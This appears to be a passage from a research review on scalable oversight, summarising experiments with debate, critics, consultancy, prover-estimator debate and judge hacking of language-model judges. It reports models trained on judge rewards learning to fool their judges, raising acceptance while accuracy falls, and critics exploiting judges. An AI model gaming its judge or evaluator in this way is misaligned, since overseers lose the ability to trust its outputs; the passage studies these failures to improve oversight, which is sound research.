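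On programming questions, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval raised the win rate but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. On puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Strengthening the critic made no clear difference on programming, puzzles or Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs, where having it think longer worked better than debate.

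A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the ordinary critic's benefit may come from giving the judge several chances to assess a solution, which makes the judge's score less erratic. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the choice of solutions. Selecting the most damaging critique from the same number added little, except on programming questions where the proposer could reply.

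A stronger critic did help on some individual questions. In one, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a network. For a line of three points with the walker starting in the middle, the program's formula gave 6. A weak critic also calculated 6 and found no error, leaving the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critic said the correct figure was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

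The correct figure is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach one end and then an average of four more to reach the other. The judge correctly rejected the program, but it was persuaded by a wrong calculation.

In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, critics that didn't learn during training were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. This may be because a proposer in training can learn tricks that work on every problem. Best-of-N selection starts afresh with each question, so the proposer can't carry a trick from one to the next.

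Other results from the DeepMind experiment support this explanation. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the gap between rewards on training problems and new ones widened much more when rewards were based on true answers than when they came from the judge. What a model learned about pleasing the judge transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks learned across questions, and that its proposers may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to become useful.

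### Debate, consultancy and the judge's average opinion

A 2026 version of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits added consultancy and used six sets of images. Each image was divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw only four of them. A consultant chose all four to support its answer, while in a debate an opponent chose two of the four to undermine that answer. The players were search programs, so the researchers could vary how strongly each player exploited the judge without having to train the player.

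The judge had learned from randomly chosen cells. As consultants became better at exploiting it, their answers became less accurate, by 3 to 23 percentage points depending on the images. In debates, accuracy stayed roughly level. With debaters and consultants at full strength, debate was more accurate than consultancy on all six image sets, by about 5 to 23 points.

But debate had a much smaller advantage over averaging the judge's opinion across all 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, with nobody selecting the evidence. On every set, this average either came within 3 points of debate or beat it. The opponent helped mainly by stopping the first player from finding the rare selections that misled the judge.

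When the researchers trained judges on the cells that players actually chose, debate lost its advantage. When these judges could also see the first player's answer, that answer was correct 94.4% of the time on handwritten digits after consultancy and at most 94.1% after debate. A judge trained on the kind of evidence advocates select may not need an opposing debater to avoid being misled.

This result may not extend far beyond images. A few random patches of a digit often reveal which digit it is, but a few random lines from an eighty-page lease would rarely settle a dispute about it. The players also could only show evidence, not explain it. Still, the experiment gives a simple check for language models, which is to compare debate with the judge's average opinion over many samples.

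### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Prover-estimator debate replaces the critic with an estimator that gives the probability of each smaller claim. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to debate this way about short stories. More capable models, rather than a human judge, checked the claims at the end of each debate.

Neither player learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. A measure of how much the prover differed from the original model hardly changed during training. In one transcript from a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims became less relevant to the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the story. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better after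 120 rounds of training over four days.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can find, and argue that the problem isn't only one of scale. But they list small models and short debates among the experiment's limits, and they don't think the result refutes the theory. The result shows that a player can fail to learn a good strategy even when one exists, which is the problem Lechner and colleagues raised. It can't show whether a capable prover would deceive a capable estimator, because the experiment had neither.

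The questions may also have been a poor match for the theory, whose guarantees require arguments that still hold when they contain small mistakes. The answer to a question about a story can depend on a single sentence.

### How much depends on the judge

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether it depends on the gap between the two or only on the quality of the judge. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with several judges, in 12 pairings, without critics. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, over 150 training steps.

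| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but the trained model's accuracy rose only slightly at most. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Judges of the same size also differed, and the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters was far harder to fool than the OLMo judge of that size.

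Training the same small model on true answers didn't detectably improve it either, so the judge may not be why it failed to improve. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points when trained on true answers and at most 3.7 points when trained with any judge.

To measure how badly training had fooled a judge, Wang took the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start and calculated what share it later accepted:

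(wrong answers accepted now − accepted at the start) / (1 − accepted at the start).

For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 22% of the larger model's wrong answers at first and 54% later, which gives a value of about 0.41. Judges that were initially better at scoring right answers above wrong ones had lower values, with a correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings.

One comparison contradicts the idea that a larger gap in the judge's favour protects it. The 3B judge was about six times the size of the model it scored, and the 7B judge was about five times the size. Training fooled the 3B judge by more than half after about 26 steps, but took about 90 steps to do the same to the 7B judge. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not fully separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and it could solve the problems about as well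 as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case debate is meant for, in which the judge is weaker than the debaters.

The mistakes the judges missed were often simple. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have exposed the error by redoing the addition, though the experiment didn't test whether this would have changed the judge's verdict.

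In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how debate outcomes change as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. They measured the general ability of many models with Elo ratings based on users' preferences, then had the models debate and judge. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Results were similar on two of three other question sets. Engels and colleagues think this is promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

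Their estimate for a large gap is less encouraging. They imagined a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. At a total gap of 400 Elo points, users would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. For that gap, they estimated that debate would have a 51.7% chance of success even with the best number of steps, compared with 50% for a judge who guessed.

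That estimate is extrapolated from trends among debaters that followed instructions and had never been trained on verdicts. Training could make debaters better at exposing errors, as the proposers' progress in the DeepMind experiment suggests. Or it could make them better at exploiting the judge, as the critics in that experiment did when they had no word limit.
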